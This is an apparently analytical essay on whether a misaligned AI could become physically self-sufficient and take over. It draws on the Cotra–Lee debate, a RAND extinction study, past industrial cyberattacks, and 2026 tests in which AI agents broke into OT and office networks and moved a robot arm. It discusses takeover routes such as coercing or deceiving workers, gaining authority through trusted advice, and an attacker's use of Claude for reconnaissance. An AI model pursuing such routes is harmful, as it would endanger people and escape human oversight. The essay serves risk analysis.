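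Later in 2026 she found that some of her forecasts for the year had been too cautious. Her examples in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) are software tasks and research mathematics, so they bear on her date for self-sufficiency only if mental ability is what limits robots. In her debate in Asterisk, she said that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, and that she suspects their brains limit them more than their bodies do.

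Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over before it was self-sufficient, while it still depended on people for key physical work. It could get the industry it lacked by manipulating or coercing them. An AI that tried to take over early would have to take steps towards supplying itself, and she suggests that people watch for those steps.

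## The view that the physical world would hold an AI back

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects the physical world to slow AI down far more than Cotra does. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within ten years. In their debate in Asterisk, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of 50 years. Cotra recalled him saying that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but that it wouldn't have enough physical bodies to operate.

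### Machines that work but spread slowly

Lee's main example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries someone's lunch at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he went to see the robots at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote an article saying they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why. He thought it probably took time to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, people had to maintain them, and delivering lunches didn't earn much. He didn't think the company had needed a major hardware breakthrough.

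He tells a similar story about the self-driving taxi company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to have them built and to get approval from regulators before most taxis are driverless.

Some of these delays wouldn't affect a hostile AI. It wouldn't wait for a regulator if it could avoid one, and it might not care whether its robots made a profit. But it would care about reliability, because a robot that gets one task in a hundred wrong is poorly suited to work in a power station, whoever controls it.

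Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that a robot body was good enough and production was doubling every year, he would extrapolate that growth as people do for solar panels and batteries. At that rate, an industry making 10,000 robots a year would be making about ten million a year a decade later. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once manufacturing starts to scale up, but he objected that robots also have to last. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

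Repair matters more as the number of robots grows. Lee said that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing them. Suppose, hypothetically, that it instead ran ten million robots, each broke down once a week, and one robot could repair 20 others in that time. Half a million robots, only 5% of the total, could do all the repairs. But factories would also have to supply parts for ten million repairs every week, and the parts would have to reach the right places.

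Lee would count a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong. He thinks that if cheap, reliable robots became common, they could do most tasks even with clumsy hands, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

### Tasks scattered across the world

Lee argued that a humanoid robot makes no sense for most jobs today, because a simpler machine can do 90% of the work more cheaply and a person can do the rest, such as setting a box of parts next to the machine. He expects firms to automate 95–99% of many jobs and keep hiring people for the remainder. Binder replied that the people freed from the automated work could move to the remaining work. Lee's point is that this work is spread across many places. A mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person in Chile, and someone also has to climb telephone poles,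 crawl under buildings to connect cables, and fell trees.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would need. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work, while a few thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces did the rest under an AI's direction. Lee thought it would take far more than thousands, and probably tens of millions, though he admitted he didn't know the number. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it.

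She would like researchers to identify what people still do at each step of the whole supply chain, including at power plants and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The number of people needed matters for takeover because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands might be able to coerce that many, or find that many volunteers. Forcing tens of millions to keep working would be much harder.

However, Lee thinks that if people were willing, an AI could run a whole society by instructing them through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes they wouldn't be willing. This limits what his argument can show about takeover, because an AI that could get people to follow its instructions might control industry long before it could do without them.

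### Chip plants without their staff

Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, the working skill that nobody has written down. If everyone employed in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after very particular things, such as the settings that keep one machine from developing a certain fault, and he expects that other industries depend on similar knowledge.

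Cotra replied that companies will already have used reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts) to train AI on these skills, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra added that AIs may become so good at learning in general that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and work the rest out by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that training AI to do the work of a chip plant's staff would be very profitable. It would save some salaries, but he supposed that the plants had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix things. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suggested that the difficulty of passing on unwritten expertise might be the main obstacle to building them. So both think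 companies have a reason to teach AI these skills, but they differ on how much of the skill companies could capture.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chip-making depends on many thousands of components, and that few people may have enough incentive to train an AI to make the obscure ones. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make most of these. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of text.

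Cotra relies more on fast learning in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines could just barely keep a sector going without any human workers. No major sector has reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised farm yields enormously, but they would produce nothing without people. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and then to speed up, until it produces AIs that can learn skills such as mining and chip-making from far less data. She thinks that making AI without people would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. Lee's central argument is that this last stage is the slow one.

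Forecasters also disagree about when such fast learners will exist. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said that AI's need for so much data would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had automated AI research. He thinks that automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave only about a 20% chance that AIs would surpass every human expert before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040, which is still much earlier than Lee's median for self-sufficiency.

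The better of Cotra's replies seems to be that an AI could learn quickly, since that argument doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen which skills the AI would need. But a fast learner still has to run its trials on real machines. It might need ten attempts where a person needs a thousand, and each attempt would use materials and time on equipment that could otherwise be making chips.

Lee's thought experiment is also harsher on the AI than most takeovers would be, because the staff vanish overnight and nobody has prepared. An AI that planned ahead could keep the engineers at work, watch them and ask them questions for years. Tacit knowledge is a much weaker obstacle to running a chip plant that still has its staff.

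### Deployment as the limit

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor offer a more general explanation of delays like Starship's. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Even if invention became extremely fast, they argue, developers would still have to make products reliable and organisations would still have to change how they work. They therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

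One of their examples is the electrification of factories. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified their plants gained little until they redesigned the entire layout around production lines. They also had to reorganise the work and change how they hired and trained people, and they could only find out what worked by experimenting.

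Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took over two decades, because expanding the tests faster would have been unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of the knowledge inside organisations is tacit, so AI may have to go through this loop separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Firms may also refuse to share their data. If so, Cotra's hope that companies will train AI on all the skilled work looks optimistic.

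This is good evidence about how fast owners adopt a technology when they can take their time, but weaker evidence about how fast a determined builder could go. Part of the 40-year delay was a search for better layouts, which an AI could probably shorten, and part was owners waiting until rebuilding seemed worth the money. The robot factories in *AI 2027* go up so fast because two governments fear a war and waive the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their evidence doesn't cover the case in which their opponents expect the quickest growth.

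The two sides also disagree about AI that improves itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that their reasoning would apply even to such an AI, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it. Kokotajlo's team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that self-improvement, which they expected within 2 to 10 years, would produce models capable enough to make such limits "moot". Self-improvement alone doesn't imply this, since a more capable AI might still face the same slow physical steps.

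Narayanan has since put his claim more cautiously. At a machine learning conference in July 2026, he said that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, for instance through self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and repeated that human and organisational change would limit the speed of transformation more than AI's abilities would. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

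STABL also intends to study how to remove some of the bottlenecks. For example, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing could become faster without waiting for today's rules and procedures to change on their own. If institutions can speed up deployment when they want to, slow deployment is partly due to policy, and an AI that people trusted might persuade them to change that policy.

### What RAND thinks an AI would need

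*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines the physical obstacles an AI would have to overcome to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction if anyone survived.

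They examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They judged that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, although some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them too. They thought ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, but deliberate industrial-scale interference with the climate could.

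The team found that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the key physical systems behind the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to finish the job after society began to collapse.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

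If the physical systems already existed on a large enough scale, they might only have to operate as built. Surviving without people is also a little easier here than in Cotra's definition, because the AI would have to last only until it had finished rather than multiply indefinitely. Still, the RAND report's standard is much harder to meet than takeover, since an AI could rule over billions of living people without meeting it. According to the news site The Sociable, the report finds that an AI with enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions could cause considerable devastation without causing extinction.

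### The questions in dispute

In a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team said they expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and nanofactories, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual, year-on-year growth. Much of the disagreement among the three views comes down to questions of fact:

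- Can an intruder make a plant do useful work, or only stop it?
- How long does it take to convert a factory if the planning takes no time at all?
- How much physical work could an AI get done by paying for it, without the people involved learning its purpose?
- How many people does the supply chain for AI need, and how soon could durable, repairable robots replace them?
- Can AI acquire unwritten skills in months, or does each industry have to teach it separately over years?
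- Could very small machines make most of today's industry unnecessary?
- Would people notice a build-up while they could still stop it?

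## What attacks on industrial control systems have achieved

Intruders have broken machines, cut off electricity and kept car factories closed for weeks by getting into plants' computers. But there is no public case of an intruder making a plant produce something new, or even running its normal production for their own benefit. Most of these attackers wanted to do damage or extort money, so their record is a better guide to what is easy than to what is possible. Tests of AI models on industrial equipment provided another kind of evidence in 2026.

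### Attacks that damaged equipment

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on industrial equipment, was a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, two governments with a great deal of money and expertise. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, probably in late 2009 and early 2010. A security company in Belarus found the program in June 2010. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

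Stuxnet took control of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and damaged some of them. But breaking a centrifuge is much easier than keeping thousands of them enriching uranium. Iran's own engineers had full control of the plant and still had trouble keeping that model of centrifuge running.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security described an attack on a German steel mill in its annual report for 2014. The intruders reached the plant's controls through its office network. Parts of the control system failed, the staff couldn't shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency didn't name the mill or say how long the stoppage lasted. It said the attackers knew a lot about ordinary computers, industrial controls and production processes. Even with that knowledge, they are only known to have caused damage, and it isn't clear that they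 intended it.

In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have attacked three Iranian steelmakers. It published a video that appeared to show molten steel spilling onto the floor at one of them, Khouzestan Steel. The company first announced that it had to stop work until further notice. Its chief executive then said the company had thwarted the attack before it damaged the production lines, and a local news channel reported that the plant had been idle anyway because of a power cut. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much production the attack stopped, or for how long.

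An attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 was potentially more dangerous, because it targeted the safety system, which shuts the process down before it can explode or release toxic gas. Researchers named the intruders' software Triton. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. They say the intrusion lasted from May to September and caused two emergency shutdowns. Investigators found the software after the second one. The shutdowns seem to have been accidental. The safety system detected a fault and put the plant into a safe state, as designed. An intruder who wanted the plant to keep producing would have had to avoid such faults for as long as production lasted.

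### Stoppages that began in office computers

The most expensive stoppages came from attacks on business systems, in which the intruders may never have accessed the controls of a machine. In March 2019, criminals locked thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups, which took months. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into products ran at about half its usual output for the first week. At some sites, retired workers came back to help run the lines using older methods. The attack cost the company about $70 million.

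Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, discovered intruders at the end of August 2025 and shut down its own systems to contain them. Its British factories, which normally made about 5,000 cars a week, stopped for more than five weeks. They began a gradual restart on 8 October and were back to normal by mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 organisations that lost money, many of them suppliers and dealers. It warned that the figure could be higher if the attack had significantly harmed operational technology (OT), so the estimate mostly reflects the loss of business software.

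An AI could stop production by attacking whichever system was least protected, and the company might then shut itself down as a precaution. To produce cars, the AI would have to keep the business software, the controllers and the suppliers working together.

### Whether an intruder has ever got a plant to work for them

The people who attacked three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015 came fairly close to operating industrial equipment as built. They used the companies' own control systems to work switches remotely, but only to turn things off, and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to switch the power back on by hand and restored it within about six hours.

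Other intruders have used a plant's computers for their own purposes. In 2018 the security firm Radiflow found cryptocurrency-mining software on the control network of a European water utility. The intruders presumably earned something from the mining, which used the utility's computers but not its pumps.

A laboratory demonstration came closer to changing a product. In 2016, Sofia Belikovetsky and colleagues tampered with a 3D-printed drone propeller so that it broke in flight. 3D printers are among the most flexible manufacturing machines, and this one already had its material loaded, so an attacker with the same access could presumably have printed a different small part. But a person would still have had to collect the part from the printer, and very few factories consist of 3D printers.

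Intruders have profited from plants mainly by extortion. In May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days and paid the criminals roughly $4.4 million, around half of which the US government later recovered. An AI could spend a ransom on goods, but it would need many such payments, or much larger ones, to buy serious industrial capacity. Hyundai's plant in Georgia cost more than 1,700 times as much as Colonial's ransom. A credible threat to stop hundreds of plants at once might be worth far more, and it could serve the kind of coercion Cotra imagines, in which an AI makes people supply the industry it lacks.

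No attacker is known to have hijacked production, but that is only weak evidence that nobody could. A criminal has little use for ten thousand tonnes of steel and would need many lorries to move it. A government that wants steel can buy it. Few people with the necessary skills have had a reason to try, but an AI that needed robots or chips would have one.

### Attacks on controllers in 2026

Attackers interfered with industrial controls repeatedly in 2026, and again the results were disruption and damage. TechRadar's *US agencies warn Iranian hackers are targeting American critical infrastructure* describes a campaign against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Rockwell Automation, which disrupted victims' operations and cost them money. In July, the FBI, CISA, NSA and other US agencies updated their warning about the campaign, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable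 Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), because they had also seen attackers target controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the NSA is its signals intelligence agency.)

Over the six months to mid-October, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

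A cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Telegraph blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The government confirmed the incident without attributing it to anyone, and officials wouldn't identify the plant. The Financial Times described it as a "peaker", which provides power for short periods when demand is high. Many of Britain's peakers run for only a few hours a week, and the government said there was never a risk to the wider energy system.

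In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI and other US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write tools against Siemens controllers. The agencies listed manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, and food among the most targeted sectors. They said AI was dramatically reducing the expertise and time needed to develop working tools, and thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their own abilities to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also described the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

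The agencies' list of possible consequences is a good summary of what experienced defenders worry about. It includes interrupted production, injuries, broken equipment and knock-on effects at other sites, but not attackers using a plant to make things for themselves. However, the agencies also mention the theft of process recipes and control strategies, which could be valuable to an AI that wanted to run a plant because they might show how the owner gets good output from the equipment.

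In January, an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to investigate it. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), the industrial security firm Dragos says Claude identified equipment that might give access to the plant's controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those controls. According to Pogorelec's summary of the findings, the AI invented nothing new but reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach.

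### AI agents in test plants

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that does a lot of cybersecurity work, went further in its own laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, where it built a test network to stand in for a manufacturing plant. The network had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm, arranged in separate zones as in a working factory. The firm told the AI models where the network's boundaries were, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on operational technology.

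*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in all eight scenarios. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, the models found a robot arm, took control of it and moved it. The rules required them to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

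Ordinary defences helped somewhat. Pogorelec reports that security tools slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another approach. A skilled engineer could have done most of what they did. The models were mainly faster, covering in a single run work that used to take several specialists days.

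This is strong evidence that current AI can navigate industrial equipment it has never seen before, because much of the equipment was real and the models started with so little information. But the laboratory was isolated, and nobody depended on its output. Moving an arm is also a modest goal, since on a production line the arm would have to pick up the right part and place it correctly thousands of times a day, in step with the machines on either side. None of the objectives Pogorelec describes involved making anything. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers other tests, which found that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on PLCs, but this is also far from production.

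The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models on one network that simulates industrial controls, called Cooling Tower. The Decoder, a technology news site, says it represents the sort of control technology found in power plants and factories. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the parts that simulate ordinary office computing, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial controls. A month later, a newer version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes an AISI post saying that no model had done so before.

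*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's hardest test network, Zero Energy, as the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it doesn't simulate a plant. Experts spent five months building it and expected it to resist attack for some time. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help on every completed run, although the network's designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

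GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within five hours, though many would not.

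Zero Energy is still relevant to factories because an intruder can often reach a plant through its office network, as at the German steel mill. Mythos Preview also got stuck on office computing in April. Eight months later, newer models could reliably break into a much better defended office network, so the same obstacle probably wouldn't delay them for long today.

It is harder to say how well any of these results would carry over to a working plant. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, contrasts the controlled conditions that AI security researchers often assume with those in real infrastructure, where operators can't easily stop for tests, combine old equipment with new, and depend on systems whose workings they can't inspect. The review mainly covers defences, but an attacker would face the same conditions. A real plant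 could be harder to control than a laboratory because nobody has written down every repair and workaround. It could also be easier to break into, since old equipment often has weak security.

### Why control of the machines is not control of production

Suppose an intruder took over a production line with 200 stations, all of which had to work for the line to produce anything. The intruder could stop the line by disabling just one station. If each station worked 99.9% of the time, and breakdowns were independent, the whole line would run about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). If the intruder reduced each station's uptime to 99%, the line would run only about 13% of the time. Real lines keep some half-finished products between stations, which reduces the effect, but small drops in reliability still add up quickly.

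The machines also need materials. An intruder could use up what was in the building, but a car plant keeps little stock because most parts arrive shortly before the line needs them. With access to the purchasing software, they might keep deliveries coming for a while, as long as the company kept paying its bills and no supplier questioned an order. A new product would probably need different materials and new fixtures.

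People would also have to be at the plant, at least to restart equipment after a fault. Hyundai's 1,200 workers in Georgia would notice if their car plant started making something else, and any of them could press an emergency stop.

Safety interlocks make the staff even more important. An interlock prevents a machine from doing something dangerous, such as moving while a guard door is open. After an interlock stops a machine, a worker often has to check and reset it in person. This helps an intruder who wants the machine to stay off, but an intruder who wants to use the machine to make something has to get somebody to reset it.

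Staff can also take back control by operating equipment manually, which a remote intruder can't do. Norsk Hydro's workers kept much of the company running by hand, and Ukraine's engineers restored power by going to the substations. The staff's advantage may shrink as plants become more automated. Norsk Hydro was lucky that some of its retired workers remembered the old methods and were willing to come back, and a plant designed for robots from the start might have no manual methods to return to.

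Breaking into existing plants looks like the least promising way for Yudkowsky and Soares's AI to use them for production, though it is plainly effective for sabotage. The barriers matter much less if the owner has invited the AI in, because the suppliers, workers and maintenance crews would then all cooperate with it, at least until they learned what it wanted. The record of cyberattacks therefore has little bearing on Christiano's scenario, in which AI already runs the factories before any takeover.

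### What plant-specific knowledge could change

A defender of the existing-industry view could reply that past intruders achieved little because they didn't understand the plants well enough, and that AI will understand them. Knowledge of a particular plant has been hard to get. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges like Iran's, which few attackers could have obtained. In 2000, a man took control of sewage pumps in Queensland, Australia, dozens of times over about two months and spilled some 800,000 litres of raw sewage. He was unusually well prepared because he had worked for the company that installed the control system.

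AI is making this knowledge easier to get. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that there might be only 12 examples of a given industrial system in the world, so attackers used to have little reason to study it. With a language model, he said, studying it takes "$3 and three minutes". Harry Thomas, the founder of the OT security firm Frenos, said hackers can now get from AI what they might once have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system. Samuel Linares of Accenture thinks AI could guide even someone who knows nothing about OT into doing very dangerous things.

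These people sell security, and they were talking about attacks rather than production. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for a security company, was more restrained. He expects AI mainly to increase the number and speed of ordinary attacks, since much of what he has seen in OT didn't require anything novel. AI also helps defenders. Wieczorek thinks they could use it to design protection for equipment so rare that no company would previously have bothered to protect it. But plant owners may be slow to install that protection, because fixing a weakness can mean interrupting the process.

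Still, an AI that understood a plant thoroughly could do more than earlier intruders. It could keep the process within safe limits, spot a fault before it ruined a batch, and give the workers sensible instructions. If the workers believed those instructions came from their managers, the AI might be able to operate the plant as built, which is well beyond what any publicly recorded attack has achieved. But the AI couldn't supply missing fixtures or materials itself, so converting the plant would still depend on people and suppliers and would take as long as they needed.

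The AI might not have to deceive anyone about its position. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity company that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults and plan maintenance. During an emergency, the assistant recommends something unsafe but plausible, and a rushed operator accepts it. In their example, an outsider has corrupted the assistant's information, but a misaligned assistant could give harmful advice without outside interference. It could also give excellent advice for years and gradually gain more authority. It would then have both the knowledge and the workers that intruders have lacked.

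In Booz Allen's most ambitious test, the models only had to make the robot arm move. A test of whether AI can run production would have to count finished goods. With an owner's permission, researchers could let an AI run a small group of machines for a month, recording how many parts passed inspection and each time a person had to step in.

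## How long a factory needs to make something else

An AI that wanted a plant to make a new product would have to retool it, whether it had broken into the plant's computers or the owner had put it in charge. The time this takes varies widely. In 2020 General Motors (GM) delivered its first ventilators one month after its first call with the company that had designed them. General Dynamics had 20 years' experience of making artillery shell bodies, but in March 2026, more than three years after the company won the contract, its new plant in Texas still hadn't made an acceptable one. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, gives a range of 6 to 10 months for retooling a US car plant.

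### The stages of a conversion

Converting a factory involves design, suppliers, tools and fixtures, installation, qualification and ramp-up. These stages overlap, and companies rarely publish a date for each, but dates are available for nearly every stage of GM's ventilator project.

Design went quickly because Ventec Life Systems, a small firm near Seattle, already made a working ventilator. GM and Ventec first planned to build that model. It had more than 700 components, and the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it in 2017, according to *V.P. Mike Pence Tours GM and Ventec's Ventilator Facility*. They then settled on a simpler version called the V+Pro. GM still had to work out how to make it in large numbers.

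Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April* dates the companies' first calls to 17 and 18 March 2020. GM contacted its suppliers on 20 March, and within 72 hours it had a plan for sourcing every part. Finding suppliers takes far longer if nobody is equipped to make the part yet. The US Army, for instance, is setting up new sources of shell bodies and doesn't expect them to be available until December 2028.

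Public accounts usually combine the time for making tools and fixtures with the time for installing them. Crews began preparing GM's site in Kokomo, Indiana, on 25 March and mass production of ventilators started in mid-April, so the two steps together took about three weeks. The work was easier because ventilators are small enough for people to assemble at benches. A car plant needs conveyors, welding robots and fixtures as big as a car body. Denain and Rivière put the conversion of Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles at 8 to 10 months. The shell plant in Texas, which needed heavy forging equipment, took 18 months from contract to official opening.

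During qualification, a manufacturer shows that its equipment makes a product that meets the specification. Britain's medicines regulator told government auditors that approving a ventilator could normally take 18 to 24 months, but in 2020 it had only a few weeks. A hostile AI could skip regulatory approval, but it would still have to do the testing.

GM took most of the summer to ramp up production. It planned to ship about 600 ventilators in April, almost half of the 30,000 by the end of June, and the rest by the end of August. General Motors (2020) announced that it had completed the order in 154 days, finishing a ventilator about every seven minutes. ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators* reports that most ventilator plants made only tens of units a week at the time. Ventec had been making 150 to 200 a month, and GW Today's *GW Alumni Boost Ventilator Production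 for COVID-19 Relief* reports that it could by then make up to 12,000 a month at two plants. The first ventilators arrived a month after the first call, and the last arrived four and a half months after that.

### Why a finished design mattered

The British government tried new and existing ventilator designs at the same time. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) describes how officials appealed to industry in March 2020, sifted more than 5,000 responses and supported 17 participants. Officials paid for components and factory space before they knew which designs would work, and expected to spend £113 million on ventilators that they never bought.

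All four designs the government eventually ordered came from existing machines. About 11,700 of the 15,200 ventilators were modified anaesthesia machines from the medical firm Penlon. A group of car, aerospace and other manufacturers built them on a much larger scale than usual. Five new designs might have met the standard with more time, but by May and June the government no longer needed them. Even with existing designs, manufacturers had made only about 200 machines by mid-April, a month after the appeal. They had made 12,300 by the end of June.

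Designing a new ventilator was difficult partly because the specification kept changing. Officials issued four versions between 14 March and 10 April, as doctors learned more about treating the disease. An AI could have redesigned the machine overnight each time, but it would still have had to wait for doctors to learn what patients needed.

Derek Hill, a professor who had advised some of the teams, told the Science Media Centre (2020) that scaling up existing designs had worked better than having talented people with no experience of ventilators create new ones. A very capable AI might have that experience, so his point applies less to it. But an AI in a hurry would still do best to pick a product that somebody already makes.

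### Car plants, bombers and rubber

*AI 2027* cites American industry's record in the Second World War. The US government halted civilian car production in February 1942, and the carmakers switched their plants and workers to military production. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, states that American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944. Output grew by an average of about 65% a year while the industry moved from handwork to mass production.

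Ford built the most famous of these plants, Willow Run in Michigan, from scratch to make the B-24 bomber. The plant finished its first aircraft in September 1942 and only 56 by the end of that year, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Ford's production methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the bomber, and each change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* recounts that critics started calling the plant "Will it Run" and that Senator Harry Truman visited twice to find out what was wrong.

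Willow Run reached its target of a bomber an hour in April 1944, when it produced 453 in 468 working hours. History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* instead gives a peak of 428 aircraft in August 1944. By either account, Ford, one of the world's most experienced mass producers, needed more than a year and a half to go from its first complete bomber to full output.

A good AI planner could have saved some of that time by updating the drawings and the line layout as soon as the government asked for a change. It might also have found improvements that Ford's engineers found later, such as casting some parts instead of riveting them, or using hard steel dies that lasted longer than soft ones. But many of the changes to the bomber came from combat experience, which nobody had when Ford designed the line. The workers also needed practice. At another company's San Diego plant, building a B-24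 took 24,800 hours of labour at the start of 1943 and 14,500 a year later.

Car factories were little use for making synthetic rubber. Japan had captured most of the world's natural rubber supply, so the US government had to pay for new chemical plants. Denain and Rivière calculate that output grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, the fastest growth of any case they studied. It still took four years to build up the industry from almost nothing.

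### Artillery shells since 2022

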